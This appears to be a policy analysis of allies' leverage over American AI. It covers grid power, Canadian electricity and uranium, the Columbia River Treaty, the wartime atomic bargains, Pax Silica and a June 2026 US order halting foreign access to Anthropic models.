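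### How far power limits American data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That equals a constant demand of about 114 gigawatts. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency counted 93 large AI sites in its November outlook, with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or an average of about 540 megawatts each.

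The hardest part is delivering power to the site. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) says that a data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. A developer who started both today could have a finished building with no power for two or three years. Generating power on site doesn't entirely avoid the wait, because gas turbines and transformers are also bottlenecks, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

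American electricity use should grow by close to 2 percent a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. The country uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so this growth would add almost 10 gigawatts of constant demand every year. Some regions are already short. PJM, which runs the grid in Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, held an auction in December 2025 for generating capacity in 2027–28. The price hit its cap, and PJM still fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target.

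Power shortages seem more likely to delay AI growth than to limit it, because companies can build in less crowded regions or pay more for turbines. The IEA also lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, and a faster grid connection doesn't help a company that can't get processors.

### Canadian electricity and uranium

Canada exported 32.7 TWh of electricity to the United States in 2025 and imported 22.1 TWh, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Market Snapshot* (2026). The exports averaged 3.7 gigawatts, enough to power seven sites of the average size in the IEA's count. Net of imports, Canada supplied an average of 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power two.

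Statistics Canada's *Electricity generation from combustibles and renewables sharply increase amid another dry year* (2026) shows that Canada's electricity exports fell from 73.1 TWh in 2016 to 32.1 TWh in 2025, as drought reduced hydroelectric output and Canadians used more power themselves. Its figures differ slightly from the regulator's. Quebec exported an average of 25.3 TWh a year from 2016 to 2022 and imported almost nothing. In 2025 it exported 4.2 TWh and imported 7.4 TWh.

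Canada's electricity exports recovered in 2026, reaching 4.6 TWh in May, 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Canada's *Energy statistics, May 2026* (2026). A new line from Quebec to New England opened in January, and Acadia Center (2026), an American clean-energy group, reports that net imports rose from 7 to 13 percent of New England's supply between the springs of 2025 and 2026. Hydro-Québec, the provincial power company, also began deliveries to New York City under a long-term contract. CBC News' *Hydro-Québec powers up New York exports amid tightening energy reserves* (2026) reported that critics objected that Quebec's reservoirs were low and its own demand was growing.

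A sudden halt to Canadian electricity exports on a very cold day could cause serious trouble in New England, where gas for power plants can also run short. But the halt would hurt households and hospitals well before it hurt frontier AI, because the largest AI data centres are mostly in other regions. Over a few years American utilities could replace 3.7 gigawatts with new plants, though like other buyers they would have to wait for turbines.

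**Uranium** gives Canada a larger share of an American market, but withholding it would take longer to have an effect. Canada supplied 32 percent of the uranium that American reactor owners bought in 2025, or about 15 million pounds, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). The owners held 118 million pounds at the end of the year, which could replace Canadian deliveries for almost eight years if they could use all of it. The usable reserve is smaller because some of that uranium is already moving through enrichment and fuel plants.

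American mines produced only 1.4 million pounds of uranium in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* (2026). But Kazakhstan, Australia, Uzbekistan and Namibia together supplied 54 percent of American purchases, and several of them could probably sell more. Canada had much more leverage in the Second World War, when it was one of very few sources of uranium for the atomic bomb.

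### Ontario's surcharge

In March 2025 Ontario tried to use its electricity exports against American tariffs. From 10 March, Premier Doug Ford put a 25 percent surcharge, or $10 a megawatt-hour, on power sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. *Ontario Imposes 25% Tariff on Electricity Exports to the United States* (2025), a note by the law firm Blakes, explains that the province did this with a new regulation under its Electricity Act and a letter of direction. Ford also threatened to "shut the electricity off completely" if Washington escalated, according to Michigan Public's *Ontario slaps 25% increase on electricity exports* (2025).

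President Trump responded on 11 March by threatening to double the coming tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, from 25 to 50 percent. By about three o'clock that afternoon, Ford had agreed to suspend the surcharge. Fox Business' *Ontario premier backs down, suspends electricity surcharge on US* reported that Lutnick agreed in return to meet Ford in Washington two days later. Quinn's *Ontario Pausing US Electric Tariffs Pending Talks* reported that Ford told reporters the suspension was temporary and the province still had the surcharge as a tool.

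The American tariff threat was far larger than Ontario's surcharge threat. The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, puts Ontario's power sales to the United States at about C$700 million a year, so the surcharge would have raised at most C$175 million (about US$120 million). Canada was selling the United States more than US$15 billion of steel and aluminium a year, so another 25 points of tariff would have come to at least US$3.75 billion, roughly thirty times as much. American buyers would have paid part of either charge, so the harm to each side would have been smaller than these sums, but still very unequal.

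Trump dropped the extra tariff that day, which put Ontario roughly back where it had started. In June 2025 the United States raised its metals tariffs to 50 percent for nearly every country, including Canada, and Ontario did not restore the surcharge in response.

Crude oil gave Canada much more leverage than electricity did. Canada supplied 63 percent of American crude imports in 2025 and earned C$126 billion from them, compared with C$3.3 billion from electricity. But most of that oil comes from Alberta, whose premier had firmly opposed restricting or taxing it, so Ottawa would have had to overcome the province's opposition before using oil as leverage.

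A surcharge would be even less effective against an AI company. At $50 a megawatt-hour, power for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $440 million a year, and a 25 percent surcharge would add $110 million. Common industry estimates put the cost of the data centre and its chips at around $50 billion. The surcharge would matter little to the owner, but losing the power would idle the whole investment.

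### Data-centre sites in the north

The Nordic countries can sell electricity to American companies that run data centers there, though they can't export it to the United States. Hydroelectric power is often cheap in northern Norway and northern Sweden because transmission lines can't carry all of it south. Cold air also reduces the cost of cooling.

The operating figures below are rough estimates based on national electricity use and industry counts, and any of them could be off by a third. The planned sites are examples that companies announced in 2024 and 2025, not complete national totals.

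| Country | Operating in 2025 | Example of a planned site or group | Planned power | Developer |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Canada | About 1,000 MW | Six sites in British Columbia | About 500 MW | Bell (Canada) |
| Sweden | 300–400 MW | Strängnäs | Up to 750 MW | Brookfield (Canada) |
| Finland | About 300 MW | Mäntsälä | Up to 75 MW | Nebius (Netherlands) |
| Norway | 200–300 MW | Kvandal, near Narvik | 230 MW, perhaps 290 MW more | Nscale (Britain) and Aker (Norway) |
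| Iceland | Just over 100 MW | Keflavík | 10 MW | Nebius, in a building run by Verne |

The planned sites add up to about 1.9 gigawatts. According to O'Sullivan, the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, so these examples would provide less than 2 percent of it. American companies also have their own sites in the region, including Google's in Hamina, Finland, and Meta's in Luleå, Sweden.

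Local grids limit how much more Canada and the Nordic countries can offer. In 2025 developers asked to connect more than 16 gigawatts of data centres in Alberta, and the grid operator said it could take 1.2 gigawatts by 2028. British Columbia decided to ration power for data centres, with 300 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centres every two years. Quebec's government has to approve any new connection of 5 megawatts or more. Asianet Newsable's November 2026 account of the IEA outlook names Finland among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support. Iceland's power system is only about 3 gigawatts, and aluminium smelters use most of it.

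### What a host government controls

A host government can easily stop a data centre. It can cut the power, forbid the owner to ship the equipment out, or take over the site and pay compensation. Running the computers itself would be much harder. An American owner keeps the encryption keys, can erase a model from California, and has copies of it elsewhere. Washington could also block replacement processors, so a seized cluster would slowly lose capacity.

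American companies are also subject to American law when they operate abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a proper warrant can make an American company hand over data it controls in another country. An order like the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models would presumably apply to an American company's servers in Norway. A Norwegian hospital could then lose access to a model running on a computer a few kilometres away. Norway could shut down the computer in response, but it couldn't restore the hospital's access to the model.

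At $50 billion a gigawatt, a 230-megawatt data centre is worth about $11.5 billion, which limits how much shutting it down would hurt the Americans. That sum is less than 2 percent of what the largest US technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026, and the chips lose much of their value within a few years. If the owner had spare capacity, it would probably move its users to other data centres within hours or days. A host would need several gigawatts of fairly new equipment before threatening a shutdown would have much influence on Washington.

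Still, timing favours the ally more here than in lithography or chipmaking, because a Nordic government is the host in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Once an American company has installed its processors in Norway, it has something to lose there, and each new shipment increases the potential loss.

A host country's leverage depends heavily on who owns the processors. At Narvik the Americans are customers. OpenAI was to be the first, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent $6.2 billion of computing over five years. A Norwegian operator that owns the processors must obey Norwegian courts, and it can keep them running for someone else if an American customer leaves, though it would still need American approval for some transfers of the chips. A host with less control over the owner could at least set terms before granting a grid connection, while the developer still needs one.

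Competition between the hosts weakens their bargaining position. If Norway demanded a lasting claim on American models in exchange for 230 megawatts, the developer could go to Sweden or Texas instead. Fast grid connections are scarce enough in 2026 for a host to get a good price, but probably not much more unless the northern governments ask for the same terms.

### The Columbia River Treaty

Canada has an energy arrangement with the United States that has lasted far longer than Ontario's surcharge. The Columbia River rises in British Columbia and flows through several large American dams on its way to the Pacific. The river used to carry more water in early summer, when the snow melted, than the American turbines could use, and too little in winter. Under a treaty that took effect in 1964, Canada built three dams, Duncan, Keenleyside and Mica, to hold back summer water and release it when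 it was more useful downstream.

In return Canada has a right to half of the extra power. If *G₁* is what the American dams could generate with the Canadian storage and *G₀* is what they could generate without it, Canada gets:

E = ½(G₁ − G₀)

Engineers from both countries calculate this *Canadian Entitlement* years in advance, separately for total energy and for peak capacity. Eichenberger points out in *Columbia River Treaty update a game changer for BC amid US tensions* that it depends on what the American dams could generate, so Canada doesn't lose its share when an American operator runs a dam badly or spills water to help salmon. Just before the 2024 changes, the entitlement was about 450 megawatts of average energy and 1,140 megawatts of peak capacity. The formula therefore credited Canadian storage with about 900 megawatts of extra average output, half of which went back to Canada.

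British Columbia needed money to build the dams, so it sold the first thirty years of its entitlement to this power to a group of American utilities for $254 million. The United States paid another $64 million for sixty years of flood protection. Power prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and many Canadians came to think the province had sold too cheaply. The rights returned to British Columbia one dam at a time between 1998 and 2003. By the time of the 2024 talks, the power was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to NWPB's *Preliminary agreement reached for a modernized Columbia River Treaty*.

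American utilities had complained for years that they were paying too much. In July 2024 the two governments agreed in principle to cut the entitlement to about 60 percent of its previous level from that August, and later to less than half, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. and Canada strike deal to update 60-year-old Columbia River Treaty*. By 2033 the entitlement should be about 225 megawatts of average energy and 550 megawatts of peak capacity. Canada got new payments for flood storage and more freedom to run its dams for its own purposes.

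The Trump administration then paused the talks on turning this into a revised treaty, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Trump Administration Pauses Columbia River Treaty Negotiations As It Reviews International Engagements*. The US Senate would still have to approve a revised treaty. Meanwhile, the two sides have been applying parts of the deal through interim agreements, whose flood provisions last until September 2027, as an October 2025 opinion article in The Spokesman-Review explains. The Americans already have their reduction in the entitlement, so they have little reason to hurry, at least on power. In June 2026, BC Hydro, the provincial utility, was still running the dams and carrying out the treaty, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

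### Why Canada still has its share

Canada provides this service every year, and the United States cannot stockpile it. If Canada stopped coordinating its water releases with the American dams, the United States would lose part of the benefit the next season.

The dams are also in Canada. American engineers can't replace them by building more turbines, because they need storage upstream. Washington could use tariffs to pressure Canada, as it did with Ontario, but it would risk its own flood protection. In March 2025 some Canadians wanted to cancel the treaty over Trump's talk of making Canada the 51st state, according to Dailyfly's *Canada, U.S. Columbia River Treaty Negotiations in Jeopardy*. Neither government cancelled it, and water and power kept flowing throughout the two countries' worst trade dispute in decades.

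A formula made it easier for each side to tell whether the other was keeping its word. They argued about whether the formula was fair, but they didn't have to negotiate a new price every year. The treaty also requires ten years' notice of termination. If Washington had given notice at the start of December 2026, it would have owed Canada power until the end of 2036.

None of this kept the share from shrinking. After sixty years the Americans had other sources of power and a good argument that the formula overstated the value of Canadian storage to them, and Canada accepted about half of what it used to get. That is a real loss, but the arrangement still gained Canada more than Ontario's surcharge did, which lasted less than two days and won only a meeting.

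A northern government could copy parts of the treaty by asking for computing time instead of money. Processor-hours are as easy to count as megawatt-hours. Ten percent of the 230-megawatt Narvik site would be 23 megawatts, more than four times the power of Britain's Isambard-AI, and a local operator could set it aside without seeking approval from a company in California each time. Norway would get computers this way, but not the American models to run on them. The Americans could also leave this arrangement more easily than the one on the Columbia, since they can put their next data centre in another country.

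## An earlier bargain: uranium and scientists for the atomic bomb

Two decades before the Columbia River Treaty, Britain and Canada traded scarce inputs for a say in the American atomic bomb project. From August 1943 to January 1948, Britain had the right to veto the bomb's use. Belgium, whose colony supplied most of the uranium, got a written promise that it could take part in commercial atomic energy. The United States has since published many of its diplomatic papers on these deals, which show what American officials thought each ally's contribution was worth.

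### What each ally supplied

Britain's main early contribution was a calculation of how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, a bomb would need. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made it in March 1940. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's contribution, explains that earlier estimates were in tons, while theirs was in the region of kilograms. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full-scale effort. British scientists later joined the American laboratories, including about two dozen at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called their work helpful but not vital, though he also doubted that the bomb would have been ready for Hiroshima without Britain's early interest.

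Canada supplied uranium from a mine on Great Bear Lake and heavy water from a plant in British Columbia. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Canada also hosted a joint laboratory with the British in Montreal.

The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Edgar Sengier, who ran the mining company Union Minière, shipped more than 1,000 tons of it to a warehouse on Staten Island in 1940, and the US Army bought that ore in 1942. About two-thirds of the wartime project's uranium came from the Congo. Canada and the American West supplied most of the rest.

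### The Quebec Agreement

Britain nearly missed its chance to bargain. In late 1941 President Roosevelt suggested running the bomb project jointly, and the British, who thought they were ahead, responded coolly. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was a "dwindling asset". In January 1943 the Americans sharply restricted what they shared. Churchill asked in February for cooperation to resume and in March for a reply, according to the State Department's *List of papers* for that year. The United States had meanwhile contracted for most of Canada's uranium and heavy water, which left Britain with little prospect of building a bomb alone during the war.

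In July Roosevelt decided to resume the exchange, although his scientific advisers thought the United States could finish the bomb with little British help. His regard for Churchill and the wider alliance probably did more for Britain than anything it could have withheld. The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It has five clauses:

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
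2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to third parties except by mutual consent.
4. The American president would set the terms on which Britain could share in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered "fair and just".
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work, and the two countries would share information under rules that differed by subject.

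The agreement justifies the fourth clause by the United States' heavy production costs. Roosevelt's advisers also suspected that Britain wanted American data for a post-war industry, and Churchill offered the concession to reassure them. In effect, Britain traded a commercial share for information and a say over the weapon.

The fifth clause restricted information most where Britain knew least. Committee members and their close advisers could see everything, and scientists in the same field of research could exchange results freely. But the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants, which only the United States was building.

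The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. According to Science for Peace, the British wanted Canada on the committee because of the Montreal project. The committee allocated scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant, but it remained under the governments' control. A government could therefore disregard an interpretation it disliked, and the agreement set no penalty for doing so.

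Britain used its right of consent once, on 4 July 1945, when its representatives on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. They had no part in choosing the targets.

Roosevelt had also promised that the partnership would outlast the war. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a note the two leaders agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, committed them to full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to end it. The American copy was lost among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, so when Roosevelt died in April 1945, officials in Washington had to ask the British for a copy.

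### Buying uranium together

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium abroad. Three of its six members were American, two were British and one was Canadian. Buying together prevented the United States and Britain from bidding against each other and kept ore away from everyone else.

The trust's purchases went to the United States during the war because only the Americans had plants that could use them. Britain wanted a share afterwards, and in July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its stock grew far beyond its needs while the American plants were running short. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons, a real bargaining asset that it had largely because it had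 insisted on a share before it could use the ore.

### The Act of 1946

In November 1945 President Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a short note calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its atomic projects at home during the war and was entitled to American help with its plants. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science and would not otherwise have signed.

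The Americans also objected to the form of a new agreement. Under the United Nations Charter they would have to register it, which could disrupt the UN talks on controlling atomic energy. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead, but the Americans said this would not solve the problem.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It put the American programme under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Section 10 mattered most to Britain. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, it prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also required the Commission to restrict data on weapons and on how to produce the material for them. The commissioners concluded that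 the Act forbade them to continue the wartime partnership.

Congress had passed the law without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Its atomic energy committee learned on 5 May 1947 that half of the Congo's ore was going to Britain, and a week later that Britain could veto the use of the American bomb. Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged. Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the agreement. Britain published the text only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

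Moscow was better informed than Congress. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who helped to keep the committee's minutes from 1947, was a Soviet agent.

### Ore for information in 1948

Congress resented the veto, but the United States needed the British ore. In September 1947 the Commission's staff found that its plants could run at only a fraction of capacity without the stocks in Britain and Britain's share of Congo production. The Americans estimated that they would need 2,547 tons for 1948. At that rate, the British stock would have lasted about fifteen months.

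Vandenberg wanted to make Britain hand over uranium in return for aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. American diplomats disliked the idea, partly because they thought it would fail. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), the acting secretary of state, Robert Lovett, argued that no British government could give up such an asset for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. The Americans kept aid out of their formal offer. But Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Vandenberg had said he would have to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. Lovett opened the talks in December by warning the British that Congress might intervene.

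The three governments adopted the new terms on 7 January 1948. They called them a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, and recorded them in the committee's minutes, much as Britain had suggested in 1946. The text and annexes, in papers later published by the State Department, made these changes:

- The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's right of consent. The new terms did not require the United States even to consult Britain before using the bomb.
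- The United States would get all the Congo's ore in 1948 and 1949. If its reserve still fell too low, Britain would make up the difference from its unallocated stock. Britain's own programme needed 2,030 tons, including reserves, which left up to about 1,200 tons for the Americans.
- The three countries would exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of some reactors. Weapons were not among them. Any cooperation also had to be permissible under each country's laws, so the 1946 Act still took precedence.

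In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told Congress the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". He said the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of ore, but changed their position after the Americans explained how badly their bomb programme needed it. Derry, a Commission official, said some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without the ore deal.

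So the ore was worth a great deal to Washington, but Britain got little for it. Britain did restart an exchange that had almost stopped, and it escaped the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement, which had let American presidents limit its civilian industry. But it was nearly out of dollars and relied on the United States against the Soviet Union. In terms of the earlier bargaining formula, although refusing would have hurt the Americans badly, Britain's own outside option was probably worse.

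Under the deal, information was also much easier to withhold than ore. In a summary written about six years later, Arneson reported that the United States had consistently received most of the available ore but had shared less information than Britain wanted. He blamed the 1946 Act for the limited sharing.

Britain regained part of its say by hosting American bombers, which began using British airfields in 1948. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill publicly affirmed that any use of the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. This was much narrower than the Quebec veto, since bombers could fly from elsewhere. But the airfields remained on British soil, whereas the wartime research had gone to the United States years earlier.

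### The agreement of 1958

Britain had secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A plan for closer cooperation failed in early 1950, around the time Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from Britain's wartime mission, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and hoped the test would restore the partnership. A month later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, which put Britain behind again.

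The change came in the autumn of 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. President Eisenhower promised later that month to ask Congress to relax the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came after that promise, on 8 November, so British technical success can't fully explain the change. Alarm about Soviet missiles made Washington want capable allies, and Britain had by then been testing weapons for five years.

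In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share sensitive weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on weapons of their own. Only Britain qualified at the time. On 3 July the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy an American submarine reactor. After an amendment in 1959, Britain traded plutonium for American enriched uranium. The agreement is still in force.

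The 1958 agreement gave Britain no veto over American weapons. In that respect the Quebec Agreement was stronger on paper, but the 1958 agreement has lasted more than fifteen times as long. It rests on a law that Congress passed knowingly, and each side still receives things it wants.

### Belgium's promise

Belgium made its agreement in an exchange of letters in September 1944. Spaak (1944), in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*, promised to ensure delivery of ore containing 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. Belgium also gave the United States and Britain first refusal on all the Congo's uranium for ten years after the contract for that ore ended.

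In return, the two governments promised in clause 9(a) to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they decided to use the ore for commercial atomic energy. The clause set no deadline and did not define "equitable". The next paragraph bound Belgium much more firmly, barring it from using its own ore for energy without the two governments' agreement.

The 1946 Act got in the way of this promise too. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Gullion, 1947) records that Paul-Henri Spaak, by then prime minister, told the American ambassador that the Act had unfortunately come into conflict with the "treaty". The Commission had another objection, which it preferred not to explain to Spaak. Plants for commercial atomic energy used much the same processes as plants for bombs, and the Commission was unsure whether it wanted either in Europe. Someone at the meeting suggested sending Belgium some radioactive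 isotopes soon, as good public relations.

The Americans knew how much they depended on Belgium. In March 1948 a memorandum in the State Department's files warned that a change of government in Brussels would endanger the whole ore programme. But the ambassador had assured the Commission that the Belgians would honour the contract and not interfere with deliveries, so Washington had little reason to pay more.

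By 1951 the argument was about money. The State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* told Belgium that clause 9(a) could not take effect for some time, because nobody had yet made commercial use of atomic energy. The two governments defended a price based on the cost of production, which had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40. They had also provided, or would soon provide, $13 million for the mine and its surroundings, and they offered another $8 million over four years for a Belgian atomic programme.

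Belgium replied, in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, that cost-based pricing made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. The Congo's rich ore, it said, had no substitute and might soon run out. Union Minière calculated that the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado, while their offer to Belgium came to 40 cents a pound. If the calculation was right, matching the Colorado price on the 20 million pounds that the buyers expected over four years would have brought in an extra $40 million to $50 million.

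Belgium settled for a smaller gain. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission describe a draft agreement that gave the Congo more revenue from its uranium and gave Belgium technical help. After Congress loosened the Act in 1954, Belgium also signed agreements on peaceful atomic energy with the United States and Britain in 1955. It used American technology to build one of Europe's first pressurised-water reactors, which started up at Mol in 1962.

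Clause 9(a) was of some use to Belgium, which could cite it for a decade. Even in 1951, the Americans and British justified their offer by appealing to the clause's spirit. But Belgium had no way to make them act sooner, short of stopping ore shipments. The Congolese were not party to any of this. Their colonial government collected the taxes, and the mine had closed by the time the Congo became independent in 1960.

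### How far the comparison holds

British research and Congolese ore fared differently because Britain handed over its early findings once, while American plants needed new ore every month. Researchers who move to California are like the British scientists of 1943. Memory chips and the servicing of lithography machines are more like ore, so their suppliers should be able to avoid the fastest form of Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

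Ore was still replaceable. High American prices set off a uranium rush in the western states, and South Africa and Canada greatly increased their output. By the late 1950s the United States was one of the world's largest producers. Replacing the Congo's ore took about a decade, roughly the time estimated earlier for building a rival EUV machine. But the new mines only had to match the old ones, while a rival to ASML would have to catch up with machines that keep improving.

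Secrecy caused much of the harm in the atomic case, but it is less of a danger now because Congress knows that American AI depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. However, most recent promises to allies are in memoranda and fact sheets from the executive branch, which Congress has not approved and could override with a new law. By contrast, a published agreement among the partner governments gives Canada a fixed share of the International Space Station's use in return for its robotic arm.

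The war also made both sides less careful. Britain accepted vague wording because it wanted to get its scientists back into the project, and Roosevelt granted Britain a veto because he needed the alliance. An AI race could create similar urgency, but without a clear end like Japan's surrender. That might favour suppliers, since Washington could need them for years, but it could also give Washington a lasting excuse to delay keeping its promises.

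A right of consent would be harder to define for AI. Dropping an atomic bomb is rare and unmistakable, so both governments knew when the Quebec clause applied. People use AI models billions of times a day, and a company can make the decisions that might matter most to an ally, such as keeping a new model for internal use, in private.

Britain's eventual success in 1958 may be the hardest part to repeat. Its first bomb came seven years after the American one but still gave it a deterrent, because even an old design can destroy a city. An AI model seven years behind, however, would have almost no value in a negotiation. An ally copying Britain's route would have to stay near the frontier, and few could afford the data centres.

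## What allied supply had bought by late 2026

Britain and Belgium received written promises in return for what they supplied to the atomic bomb project. Today's suppliers have Pax Silica, the American-led group of states for securing AI supply chains, but its founding text promises them very little. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two of the best American models, with no exception for the countries that supply the chips.

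### What Pax Silica promises

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a page or two long, and most of its sentences describe what the signatories believe, encourage or seek. It lists frontier models, chips, minerals and energy among the areas where they would like to work together. The line closest to a promise of access says that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

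That line would be of little use to an ally in a dispute. "Endeavour" means only "try", and the declaration doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify whether signing makes a country one. It gives no quantities or dates, so an ally that received nothing would struggle to show that Washington had broken its word. It has no clause on disputes or withdrawal and creates no body in which members could vote. Even the flawed Quebec Agreement gave Britain and Canada seats on a committee.

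The members' duties are just as loose. They agree that it is important to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies, but the text does not oblige the Dutch, for example, to stop an ASML sale. Washington seems to read more into the declaration. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to partner countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the draft as calling a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Kazakhstan had alarmed American officials by joining both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework, and the draft said that governments could not belong to both. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter. In the passages that Stanciuc quotes, the State Department asks for loyalty, which the declaration never mentions, and offers no firmer promise of access in return.

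A second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, dates from June 2026 and has 35 signatories. They support light regulation, plan to explore exporting AI technology jointly, and "intend to work together" on aims that include expanding access to AI computing power. The statement does not entitle any signatory to processors.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, Pax Silica signatories will have a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. The related American AI Export Program sells packages of chips, models and software abroad. Foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the groups that offer these packages, although some American firms had suggested admitting trusted ones.

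Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual complaints, including that the group is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. A loose agreement is also easy to sign and brings ministers together with American officials and investors, which may be enough for a government that mainly wants investment.

### Who signed, and when

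Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

Accounts differ on whether the Netherlands was a founder of Pax Silica. On 17 December, van Gerven (2025) reported in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* that it had joined. It had taken part in the launch, but it did not sign the declaration until more than six months later. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signing in Washington. It gives the month as July, which must be a slip, because Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, had already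 reported the signing in June and dated it to Tuesday the 23rd. Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the MATCH Act on the same trip.

Germany was also missing at the start, even though Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers for every EUV machine. Germany and the European Union both joined in the same week as the Netherlands. On 25 June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature. The Commission said it hoped for stronger supply chains and new opportunities for European business.

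Taiwan and Canada attended the launch as guests and have not become ordinary signatories, although Bean counts Taiwan as part of the group. Washington therefore launched Pax Silica without the countries that make the lithography machines, their mirrors and most of the AI chips. This is unsurprising, since the agreement requires so little of anyone. Signing can't have been a condition of selling to America, because ASML and TSMC sold there throughout.

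### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has extra safeguards and is for general use. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations, many of them through the Project Glasswing programme. About 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using an earlier version, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

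On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The wording probably reflects American export law, which has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone.

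The US government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so allied governments could not read the legal grounds for a decision that affected their own hospitals and banks. Anthropic said the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, or get past its safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases (Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*).

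According to 卜's summary in *Anthropic高管：有信心"在未来数日内"重新启用 Mythos与Fable5访问权限*, the Washington Post reported that a Korean telecom company with access to Mythos had triggered the order. The two accounts could both be true.

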